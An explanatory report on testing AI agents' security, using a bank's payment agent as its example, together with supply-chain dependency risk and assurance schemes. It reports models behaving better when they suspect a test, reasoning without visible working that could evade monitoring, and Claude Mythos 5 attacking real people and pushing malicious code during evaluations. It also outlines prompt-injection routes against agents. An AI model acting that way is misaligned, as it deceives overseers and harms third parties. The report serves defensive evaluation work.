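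The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be either 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

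The simulation made better predictions than one of OpenAI's usual pre-release tests, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past. In the 13 cases where both methods made a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the prompts 7 times.

The simple assumption that the new model would behave like the last one was harder to beat. The simulation came closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer for 8. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell in advance which behaviours will change that much.

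To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own released conversations. Many of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the bank should worry more about copying its tools and harness accurately than about matching the exact mix of invoices.

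The same graders produced the forecasts and the real rates, so if they overlook a behaviour in both, the comparison will make the forecast look accurate anyway.

### Simulating tools and borrowing data

The bank can't let a test agent make real payments. OpenAI had a similar problem with coding agents, which can delete files or send data to live services. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 of their coworkers' coding sessions and had a language model simulate each tool's responses. Another model then compared the real and simulated versions of the same session and had to pick the real one.

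At first, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so another judge might still detect differences. The bank could simulate its payment system using the real system's past responses and a read-only copy of the bank's supplier records.

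Outside testers usually lack private data of this kind, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public data is better than nothing for ordinary chat, but the researchers didn't test whether it works for agents. The bank should use its own recent invoices.

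### Why replaying ordinary traffic doesn't measure resistance to attack

Suppose the bank replays 120,000 past invoices, three of which are forged, and the agent pays all three. Every attack succeeded, but the measured failure rate is only 0.0025% because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. That rate doesn't measure how often the agent fails when somebody attacks it, which is what a security claim is about.

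Those three forgeries are also out of date. The forgers wrote them to fool the bank's staff or an earlier system, and someone attacking the new agent would write different ones.

OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement. Its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and these behaviours could include the most damaging ones.

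The bank can still use replay to measure false alarms and completed payments. Replay also provides a realistic setting for attacks. Testers can plant one forged invoice in a batch of genuine ones, so that the agent gets roughly the input it would get in use.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the test doesn't represent the target deployment. OpenAI's researchers checked whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests by asking it to sort its own sessions into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of sessions from each group of traditional tests as tests. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

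Those figures measure whether the model can recognise an evaluation when asked. Newer models often raise the possibility that they are being evaluated without being asked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of unreleased models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

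Considering that it might be being tested doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but there is some evidence that it can. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it may be relevant to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

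Anthropic's review found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit sessions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes this figure from the model's system card and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Awareness of being tested can make a system look less secure as well as more secure. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as tests of its boundaries. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 37 open models and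 concluded that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model behaves in use.

Reading the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only if the agent writes its suspicions down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best in AISI's tests was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also notice a test without mentioning it.

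The bank can take some practical precautions:

- Remove clues such as a supplier called "Test Ltd" or an inbox containing nothing but attacks.
- Ask a separate copy of the model to sort test sessions from real ones, and fix whatever gives the tests away.
- Run some of the attacks twice, once with an added line saying that this is a test. If the line changes the success rate, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about testing, and the result without the line may be distorted too.

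The bank should not dismiss a failure just because the model thought it was in a test, since a payment agent that wrongly decides an invoice is part of an exercise would still send real money. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

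Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible.

### Letting an attacker adapt to the target

The attacks so far were prepared before the main test began. Next, the bank gives an attacker a private copy of the agent and lets the attacker learn from each result. Connecting an automated attacker to a new system needn't take much work. *AutoPI* (2026) requires only two functions. One lists the user's tasks and the attacker's goals, and the other plants an injection, runs the agent once and returns the transcript and whether the attack worked.

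Adaptive attacks usually reveal more weaknesses, but not against every agent. *AgentCanary* (2026) refined its attacks using the agents' responses and found that this put more pressure on most models, but some agents became more cautious, perhaps because repeated attempts made them suspicious. The bank should therefore keep the results from its fixed attacks, and start a new session for each attempt if a real attacker could do the same.

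The bank allows 800 practice queries in each of 40 scenarios, followed by one attempt on the agent itself. It also hires a skilled human tester for a week.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the claim

Suppose the bank runs 300 different attacks, each hidden in its own batch of genuine invoices. Ninety succeed against the known-vulnerable copy and none against the known-good one, so the test seems to be working. Against the real configuration, four attacks cause an unauthorised payment.

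The estimated success rate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3%. The agent fails the test because the upper bound is above the 2% ceiling, even though the estimate is below it.

The result doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2%. The bank could run a larger test, but it would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and start the count from zero. If it kept adding attempts to the first 300 and stopped as soon as the bound fell below 2%, it would give an agent with a true rate above 2% many chances to pass by luck.

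The bank also examines the four successes individually. Three persuaded the agent to pay a new account, and one persuaded it to overpay a real supplier. The bank rejects the claim for an agent with full payment permissions and considers a narrower deployment, in which the agent may pay only suppliers that an employee has verified, only to the account on file, and no more than £1,000 per payment or £5,000 per day. Program code enforces these limits, and an employee handles everything else.

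The old results were collected without the new rules, which would have blocked the three payments to new accounts. Counting those payments as blocked leaves one success in 300 and an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the agent would pass if the old results were reused.

That calculation is wrong because many of the 300 attacks were attempts to send money to a new account. An attacker who knew about the new rules would try something else, such as having a genuine invoice paid twice, getting an employee to change the account on file, or splitting a large payment into several small ones. The agent might also look for another way to complete the task when the payment tool refuses a request.

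The narrower permissions also change the claim itself:

| | Original claim | Narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Agent can pay any account | Code limits the payee, account and amount |
| What must not happen | Any unauthorised payment | A payment outside the limits, or an unauthorised payment within them |
| Who gains from an attack | Anyone with a bank account | Mainly a dishonest supplier, or someone who controls a supplier's account |
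| Largest loss | Around £48,000 per payment | £5,000 per day |
| Evidence | Attack test | Check of the code, plus a new attack test |

The bank first checks that the new rules apply to every way of moving money, including any tool that edits supplier records. It reruns the four successful attacks to confirm that the rules block the three payments to new accounts. Then it runs 600 new attacks designed for the narrower permissions, along with new controls and a new adaptive test.

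Suppose three of the 600 succeed, all by getting a genuine invoice paid twice. The upper bound on the success rate is about 1.3%, below the ceiling. The agent completes 96% of the genuine payments it is still allowed to make. The adaptive attackers cause unauthorised payments in 6 of the 40 scenarios, but none gets money to an unverified account or takes more than £5,000 in a day.

The bank accepts the narrower claim and adds a check for duplicate invoices. That check changes the configuration again, so the bank reruns the three successful attacks and a sample of genuine payments before going live. If the bank later wants to raise the limit to £10,000 or let the agent edit supplier records, it must restate the claim and run another transfer test.

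## How shared reliance on a security claim creates dependency risk

The transfer test shows how the bank's agent behaves, but other companies built and still maintain most of it. The bank relies on their claims about the model and its safeguards, and so do many of their other customers. Dependency risk is the risk a deployer takes on when its security depends on a claim that others produced, maintain or also rely on. If such a claim is false, the same attack may work on every company that relied on it.

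### How a test result loses its conditions

Several companies usually stand between a security test and the people who depend on it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds the safeguards and specialist knowledge. Each organisation controls its own components but may not see the whole system.

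Suppose the bank had bought its agent from an integrator, a company that assembles other firms' components into a product. Each company in the chain might pass on a shorter version of the same result:

| From | To | Statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Safeguard vendor | "With your filter on, none of 300 English emails made the March version of our assistant send an unauthorised message." | The attacker's knowledge and budget |
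| Safeguard vendor | Integrator | "Our filter stopped all 300 prompt injections." | The model version, the language, and the possibility that the model would have resisted without the filter |
| Integrator | Bank | "Every component has passed prompt-injection testing." | The number of attempts, and the fact that nobody tested these components together |
| Bank | Customers | "Our AI payments are certified secure." | The kind of attack, and the fact that the test involved no payments |

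The company at the end of a supply chain may not learn of a risk even if nobody intends to deceive it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not know that it created the risk. The risk may also come from the way the components interact and appear only once the system is in use.

*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) gives an example of how the third case can arise, a hospital chatbot with access to live patient records. The chatbot may misread a record if the data host's interface leaves out the context, if the agent's developer never planned for that context, or if the integrator provided no way to pass it on. Testing each component separately could miss all these problems.

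The bank may also hold separate certificates for the model, the filter and the integrator's platform, all based on the same 300 attempts. Suppose such a test has a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness. Three independent tests would all miss it 0.8% of the time, but three certificates based on one test would all be wrong 20% of the time. A certificate's date can also be misleading, since an integrator could issue one in October for a test from March. The bank should ask each supplier which test runs its certificate is based on, and count the separate runs instead of the certificates.

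### Lost defences, silent changes and no way out

Companies may remove their own defences because they trust a claim. Suppose 100 forged invoices fool a bank's AI agent, and an employee who compares invoices with purchase orders would catch 90 of them. If the bank has dropped that check because the agent was certified, it pays all 100 instead of 10. Restoring the check could take months if the staff have moved on or lost the skill. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, includes workforce deskilling among the risks in its October 2026 guidance, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

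A claim can also become outdated without the bank noticing, because a supplier further up the chain changed something. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that when organisations communicate poorly, a flaw in one model update can spread to countless products. If four components of the bank's agent each changed independently, and as often as the model services that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, there would be only about an 18% chance that none of them changed in six months.

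A bank that suspects a problem may be unable to investigate it or switch suppliers. Some suppliers' terms restrict testing, and a company that buys a model and filter as a bundle may have no way to test the model with the filter off. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that bundled services can also make switching more expensive.

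### Fifty companies and one false claim

Many companies could still fail together. Suppose 50 companies each rely on a security claim that has a 5% chance of being false, and attackers succeed against every company whose claim is false.

If the 50 claims are independent, the expected number of failures is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 1.5. If all 50 companies share one claim, the expected number is still 2.5, but the standard deviation rises to 50 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 10.9.

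If 50 companies rely on independent security claims, each with a 5% chance of failing, there's a 92% chance that at least one company fails, but ten or more fail only about once in 6,300 cases. If they all rely on the same claim, there's a 5% chance that all 50 fail together, and otherwise none do.

A bank has a 5% chance of failing whether it uses the popular supplier or a different one, so it has little reason to avoid the popular one. But 50 simultaneous failures can cost more than 50 separate ones, because the affected banks compete for the same security specialists and replacement services. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a similar conflict that Kleinberg and Raghavan described in 2021. Using the same scoring rule as everyone else can look best to each decision-maker, but the correlated mistakes can leave society worse off.

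Most companies are somewhere between these extremes, because they share some components and not others. Reliability engineers handle this with a common-cause model. Let *b* be the share of each company's 5% risk that comes from a shared cause. That cause occurs with probability 0.05*b* and makes all 50 fail. When it doesn't occur, each company fails independently with probability

*q* = 0.05(1 − *b*)/(1 − 0.05*b*),

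which keeps each company's total risk at 5%.

| Share of risk from the common cause (*b*) | Expected failures | Standard deviation | At least one company fails | Common cause makes all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 92% | 0% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 87% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 7.7 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 2.5 | 10.9 | 5% | 5% |

Even a small shared part greatly reduces how much evidence the companies' records provide. When *b* is 20%, the correlation between any two companies' failures is about 0.19. With the same correction used for ten wordings of one attack, the records of all 50 companies provide about as much evidence as those of five independent ones. An insurer or regulator that treated them as 50 independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

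The model is crude because a shared flaw may affect only the companies that use a certain feature or version. The value of *b* also has to come from outside the model, either from past failures or from running the same attacks on several deployments.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Research on other kinds of error suggests that adding a second model from another developer would reduce the shared part of the bank's risk less than the bank might hope.

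*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would have. A majority vote among five of them produced less than half the improvement expected from independent programs. The paper also cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable, so the problem may get worse as companies upgrade. In the same research, models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them, which gives the bank a reason not to have its agent's model family score the attack tests.

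Forecasting errors seem even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Possible causes include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures.

Those correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so three forecasters who all answer "about 50%" will have almost identical errors even if their reasoning was completely different. The researchers also suspect that some of the outcomes were in the models' training data.

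*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader objection. It finds that the measured agreement between models beyond chance can almost disappear, depending on what analysts count as independent and which models and questions they include. For example, if some questions are hard for all models, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones.

This objection matters less for the bank than for a study of why models agree. If an unusually difficult attack defeats both of its models, the bank loses money whether or not the models have anything in common, so it needs to know how often they fail together on attacks it may face. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends checking any measure of similarity between models against the failures that matter.

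Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second detector misses half of the attacks that the first one misses, 5% get past both. The bank can measure this overlap by running the same attacks through both detectors and counting those that neither catches.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Surveys of British financial firms, summarised by the Financial Stability Board, show increasing reliance on a few suppliers. When firms named their AI model providers, the top three accounted for 44% of the answers in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use. Outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022.

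These figures are two years old, and they don't measure how many firms rely on the same security claim. Two banks may buy different models from one developer, each with its own test results, while two others may have different suppliers that both use the same filter. Of the uses that outside companies had implemented, the firms rated only about 16% as highly important to their business, although that share may have risen as agents have improved.

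Companies that use AI for unrelated work can still share a supplier. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports on November 2026 research by the European Central Bank, which found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. An attack on a shared model could therefore affect a bank's payments and an asset manager's research at the same time.

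No single bank can see all these connections. Regulators could combine the banks' supplier records, but in 2025 the Financial Stability Board found little sign that regulators were assessing in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. Some regulators now have more power over suppliers. According to Raconteur, Britain's rules for critical third parties give regulators direct oversight of companies whose disruption could affect several financial institutions.

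### The LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that connects applications to AI models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site where developers download Python software. In *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, Schaumann (2026) warned that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner it used to check its own software for security problems.

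In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. But according to CPO Magazine, the security company SOCRadar says that the earlier Trivy attack had already affected 95% of those organisations, and that the stolen records begin on 19 March, five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The LiteLLM attack alone may therefore have exposed far fewer organisations, but most of the others would still have been exposed through a shared component, Trivy.

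Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package containing the program and everything it needs) didn't receive the bad update because the image used fixed versions of its components. They depended on the same company as the victims, which shows that a failure at a shared supplier doesn't have to affect all of its customers.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but that setting did not cover the type of file that caused the crash. Similarly, an update to the filter could disrupt a bank even if it pins its model version.

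Both incidents show how quickly a shared component can spread harm. Neither began with a false result from an attack test, and they don't show how often shared security claims are false.

### Why sharing a claim can still be better

If 50 companies can each afford 300 attack attempts, each can at best rule out a success rate above 0.99%. If they pool their budgets to test a component they all use, they can make 15,000 attempts. If none succeeds and the attempts are independent, they can rule out a rate above 0.02%. They could also hire better attackers than any of them could afford alone.

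Pooled testing may make a shared claim less likely to be false. Suppose 50 companies relying on separate claims each face a 5% chance of failure, and pooled testing reduces this to 1% for a shared claim. The expected number of failures falls from 2.5 to 0.5, but there is a 1% chance that all 50 companies fail together. If a separate failure costs a company £100,000, sharing has a lower expected cost as long as a joint failure costs each company less than £500,000.

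Shared components can also be quicker to fix. One quarantine stopped new downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions everywhere, and one notice could warn all users. If 50 companies had written their own gateways with the same weakness, each would have had to find and fix it separately.

Using more suppliers also has drawbacks. The Financial Stability Board notes that well-resourced outside providers can improve a firm's security, but too many can make its systems hard to manage. A small bank's realistic alternative to a shared safeguard may be to build a worse one itself.

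Pooled tests can cover only what the companies share. A pooled test might show that a model resists injected instructions in a standard harness, but it can't show that the bank's invoice tool passes the right labels to the model. The bank should contribute to the pooled test and spend the money it saves on testing its own connections and permissions.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
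|---|---|---|
| Independent spot checks | The chance that a false claim goes unnoticed | Weaknesses that none of the checkers look for |
| Limited permissions | The loss from any failure, even one nobody predicted | Harm within the limits, and small losses at many companies at once |
| Expiry dates | Reliance on old results | Changes that happen before the date |
| Failure notices | The time between discovering a flaw and acting on it | Flaws that nobody has discovered |
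| Tested fallback | Dependence on a service that has become unsafe | Weaknesses that the fallback shares |

Limited permissions are the best place to start because they work even if every claim in the chain is false. The bank's agent can't lose more than £5,000 a day as long as the code that enforces the limit is correct. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board consulted on draft guidance that includes giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring human or dual approval for payments above a certain value. If a supplier won't provide enough evidence, the draft suggests extra tests, closer supervision or restricting the AI to less important work. If those controls aren't good enough, a firm may decide not to use the product.

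Spot checks are much more effective when companies share the results. Suppose each of the 50 companies runs a small test with a 10% chance of exposing a shared flaw. The chance that at least one company finds it is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, if they choose their attacks independently, but only 10% if they all run the same public list of attacks. The company that finds the flaw also has to tell the others, and it may hesitate if its contract forbids publishing test results.

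A useful failure notice lets customers know whether the flaw affects them and what to do. LiteLLM published the numbers of the two affected versions, when they went online, and scripts for checking whether a system was affected. For a false security claim, the notice should also identify the configuration, the type of attack and every certificate based on the failed test. Each company in the chain should have a contractual duty to pass the notice on, because a customer such as a bank may never have heard of the company that ran the test.

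An expiry date works best alongside a rule that any relevant change ends the claim immediately. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, a model service has about a 19% chance of changing within 90 days, so a 90-day limit alone could leave the bank relying on an outdated claim. The chatbot in the hospital example has to indicate when it is running without its specialist medical model. The bank's agent could likewise report when its filter is unavailable or another model has answered, and stop making payments until somebody checks.

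The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests planning to move to another provider or do the work by hand. Either plan could fail if the bank never tries it. A backup model may use the same gateway and filter as the main one, and staff may no longer know how to process a day's invoices. The bank should switch the agent off for a day, with warning, and see whether suppliers still get paid. It should also rehearse this with other firms, since the backup provider may not have enough capacity for all of them. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, also urges firms to prepare for disruption that affects many of them at once.

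### When another test is worth paying for

Another test is useful only if the result could change what the bank does. Its value is roughly

*q* × *s* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *f* × *D*,

where *q* is the chance that the claim is false, *s* is the chance that the test would reveal this, and *L* is the loss the bank could then prevent. The second part subtracts the expected cost of false alarms, where *f* is the chance that the test wrongly rejects a true claim and *D* is the cost of the resulting delay. The bank should pay for the test if it costs less than this value.

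Suppose a false claim would let a thief take £5,000 a day for 60 days before anyone noticed, or £300,000 in total. The claim has a 5% chance of being false. If it is false, a new test has a 60% chance of revealing that. If it is true, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which would cost £20,000. The test's expected value is 0.05 × 0.6 × £300,000 − 0.95 × 0.05 × £20,000, or £8,050.

If that test finds nothing, the chance that the claim is false falls to about 2.2%. A second test that was equally accurate but tended to miss different weaknesses would then be worth about £2,900. If it repeated the first test's attacks, it would be worth much less, because it would probably miss the same weaknesses.

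A £100,000 test would be far too expensive for the bank alone. But if all 50 companies rely on the same claim and face similar losses, the test is worth about £400,000 to them together, and splitting the bill equally would cost each of them £2,000. Every company would prefer the others to pay, so an industry group or regulator may have to organise the test.

The bank can also compare the price of a test with the cost of tighter permissions. Lowering the daily limit from £5,000 to £1,000 would reduce the possible loss to £60,000 and the value of the first test to £850. If staff can handle the extra payments cheaply, lowering the limit may be a better use of money than another test.

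## How assurance schemes let one party rely on another's tests

Card makers, car manufacturers and government departments that buy cloud services have all had to decide when they can rely on a supplier's test instead of running their own. Their industries have written rules that require the supplier to state its test's assumptions and leave the customer to check them.

### Reusing evidence on chips, cloud services and car parts

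| Scheme | What the customer reuses | What the customer must check | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria: combined products | A laboratory's evaluation of one component, such as a chip | That the new software follows the chip's security guidance, and that the combination resists attack | A change to either part, or an outdated analysis of attacks |
| Common Criteria: changed versions | The certificate for the earlier version | The developer's analysis of what changed | Any change; a major one needs a new evaluation |
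| FedRAMP (US government cloud services) | An existing security assessment of the service | The agency's own settings, data and risks | A significant change, or problems that monitoring reveals |
| Service-auditor report, such as SOC 2 | An auditor's tests of the supplier's controls | The services and dates covered, the exceptions, and the controls the customer must operate | The end of the audit period, or a change in the service |
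| "Safety element out of context" (cars) | The design and test evidence for a part | That every assumption about the car is true of this car | A false assumption, or a change to the part or the car |

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing security products. The developer writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats it resists and the surroundings it needs. A laboratory then tests the product against that document. For a bank card, one laboratory evaluates the chip and another may later evaluate the payment software that runs on it. The second laboratory uses a summary of the first one's work instead of repeating it. It then checks that the software uses the chip as the chip's guidance requires, and attacks the finished card. Under European practice, the summary counts as out of date after 18 months, because attackers improve even when the chip stays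 the same.

When a developer changes a certified product, it analyses the impact of the change. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, the body extends the certificate without new attack tests. This is hard to apply to language models. Repairing one function in a card's software usually doesn't affect the other functions, but further training or rounding a model's weights can alter its behaviour anywhere. A new model version should therefore count as a major change unless tests show otherwise.

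Under a 2022 law, US agencies must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment of a cloud service is adequate, though an agency can ask for more if it shows a need. Each agency still decides whether to use the service. The provider supplies a list of who is responsible for what. For example, the provider might encrypt the stored data while the agency controls who has an account.

A SOC 2 report contains a similar list, called "complementary user entity controls". The auditor's conclusions hold only if the customer operates those controls. The report may also exclude the supplier's own suppliers, so a report on an agent platform might not cover the company that hosts the model. The auditor usually checks whether controls operated, such as whether staff reviewed alerts, so the bank can't learn from a clean report how often a forged invoice would work.

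The car industry's rule is the closest match to the bank's problem. A company that makes a braking controller may not know which cars will use it, so it might assume that the car will react to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds. The carmaker must check this assumption. If its car takes 200 milliseconds, the controller's safety evidence doesn't apply until the car or the controller changes. A filter vendor could also publish its assumptions, such as "The harness sends us every supplier document in full and labels it as a tool result." The bank could check that in an afternoon. The check matters because a wrong label was enough to make one of Liu's detectors unusable.

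All these schemes depend on someone being able to keep the certified configuration unchanged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that companies building on someone else's model often can't, since the model's owner may update it without notice. The bank can borrow the schemes' division of responsibilities, but it needs much faster triggers for review.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" route

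The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a rule specifically for reusing evidence between AI models. The chapter explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. If a developer has already assessed one model, and a second is "similarly safe or safer", the second gets lighter treatment.

The Code is voluntary and dates from July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, among others, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The duties behind the Code are legally binding, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models, fine developers up to 3% of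 their worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August.

To use the route, a developer first needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

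- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or the developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tools and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

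- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in tools and safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

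The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as from help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The main exemption is from outside scrutiny. The developer no longer has to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give other outside researchers free access to test it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office updates every six months and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. It must still assess the risks and run the benchmarks itself.

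The argument for this route is that outside evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on a new frontier model than on a smaller, cheaper version of one they have already tested. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and says it helps keep the Code focused on the frontier. The drawback is that whether anyone independent examines the model depends on the developer's own comparison.

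The second condition is also weaker than it sounds. If both models answer about half of a 100-question benchmark correctly, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real increase of 10 points. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for such uncertainty, but doesn't specify how wide. It also doesn't expressly rule out chains in which each new model becomes the reference for the next. If five successive comparisons each missed a 2-point increase, the total increase would be 10 points.

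Benchmark scores also tend to measure what a model can do. Lower scores are reassuring if the worry is that the model could help design a weapon, but much less so if the worry is that somebody will trick it, because a less capable model may be easier to trick.

### Does the route cover a new harness or deployment?

The Code applies to models rather than finished systems, but it tells developers to consider the software around the model as far as they can foresee it. Their tests must match the harness and tools they expect users to have. Comparisons between old and new models are between single versions, and versions with different tools or safeguards count as different. New tools, or a material change in how customers build the model into their systems, can require the developer to update its report. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the Code applies to agents, adds that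 the Code's list of risk sources explicitly includes learning new tasks and colluding or failing to coordinate with other AI systems.

Suppose a developer releases a small model that scores below its large one on every cyberattack benchmark. If both run in the same chat product, skipping a full assessment of the small model seems reasonable. But if the small model also gets a terminal and can run unattended for a week, the developer knows of a relevant difference, so the small model needs a full assessment.

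But this works only for differences that the developer knows about or could foresee. The developer cannot know that the bank's harness shortens long email threads and drops the label on untrusted text. A developer that never tests unusual harnesses will know of few relevant differences, so the wording "no known differences" does little to encourage such tests.

The bank can't rely on this route for its payment agent, because a £48,000 fraud isn't a systemic risk and the developer's report goes to the AI Office, not to customers. If the bank operates in the EU and builds its agent on the model, it can get technical documentation from the developer under the Code's transparency chapter, normally within 14 days of a request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also report suspected breaches through a dedicated channel, which the European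 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes.

### Writing the argument down

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, a vendor might claim that its agent resists prompt injection and offer as evidence that all 300 of its attempts failed. The argument has to explain why that evidence supports the claim, which is the difficult part for the bank.

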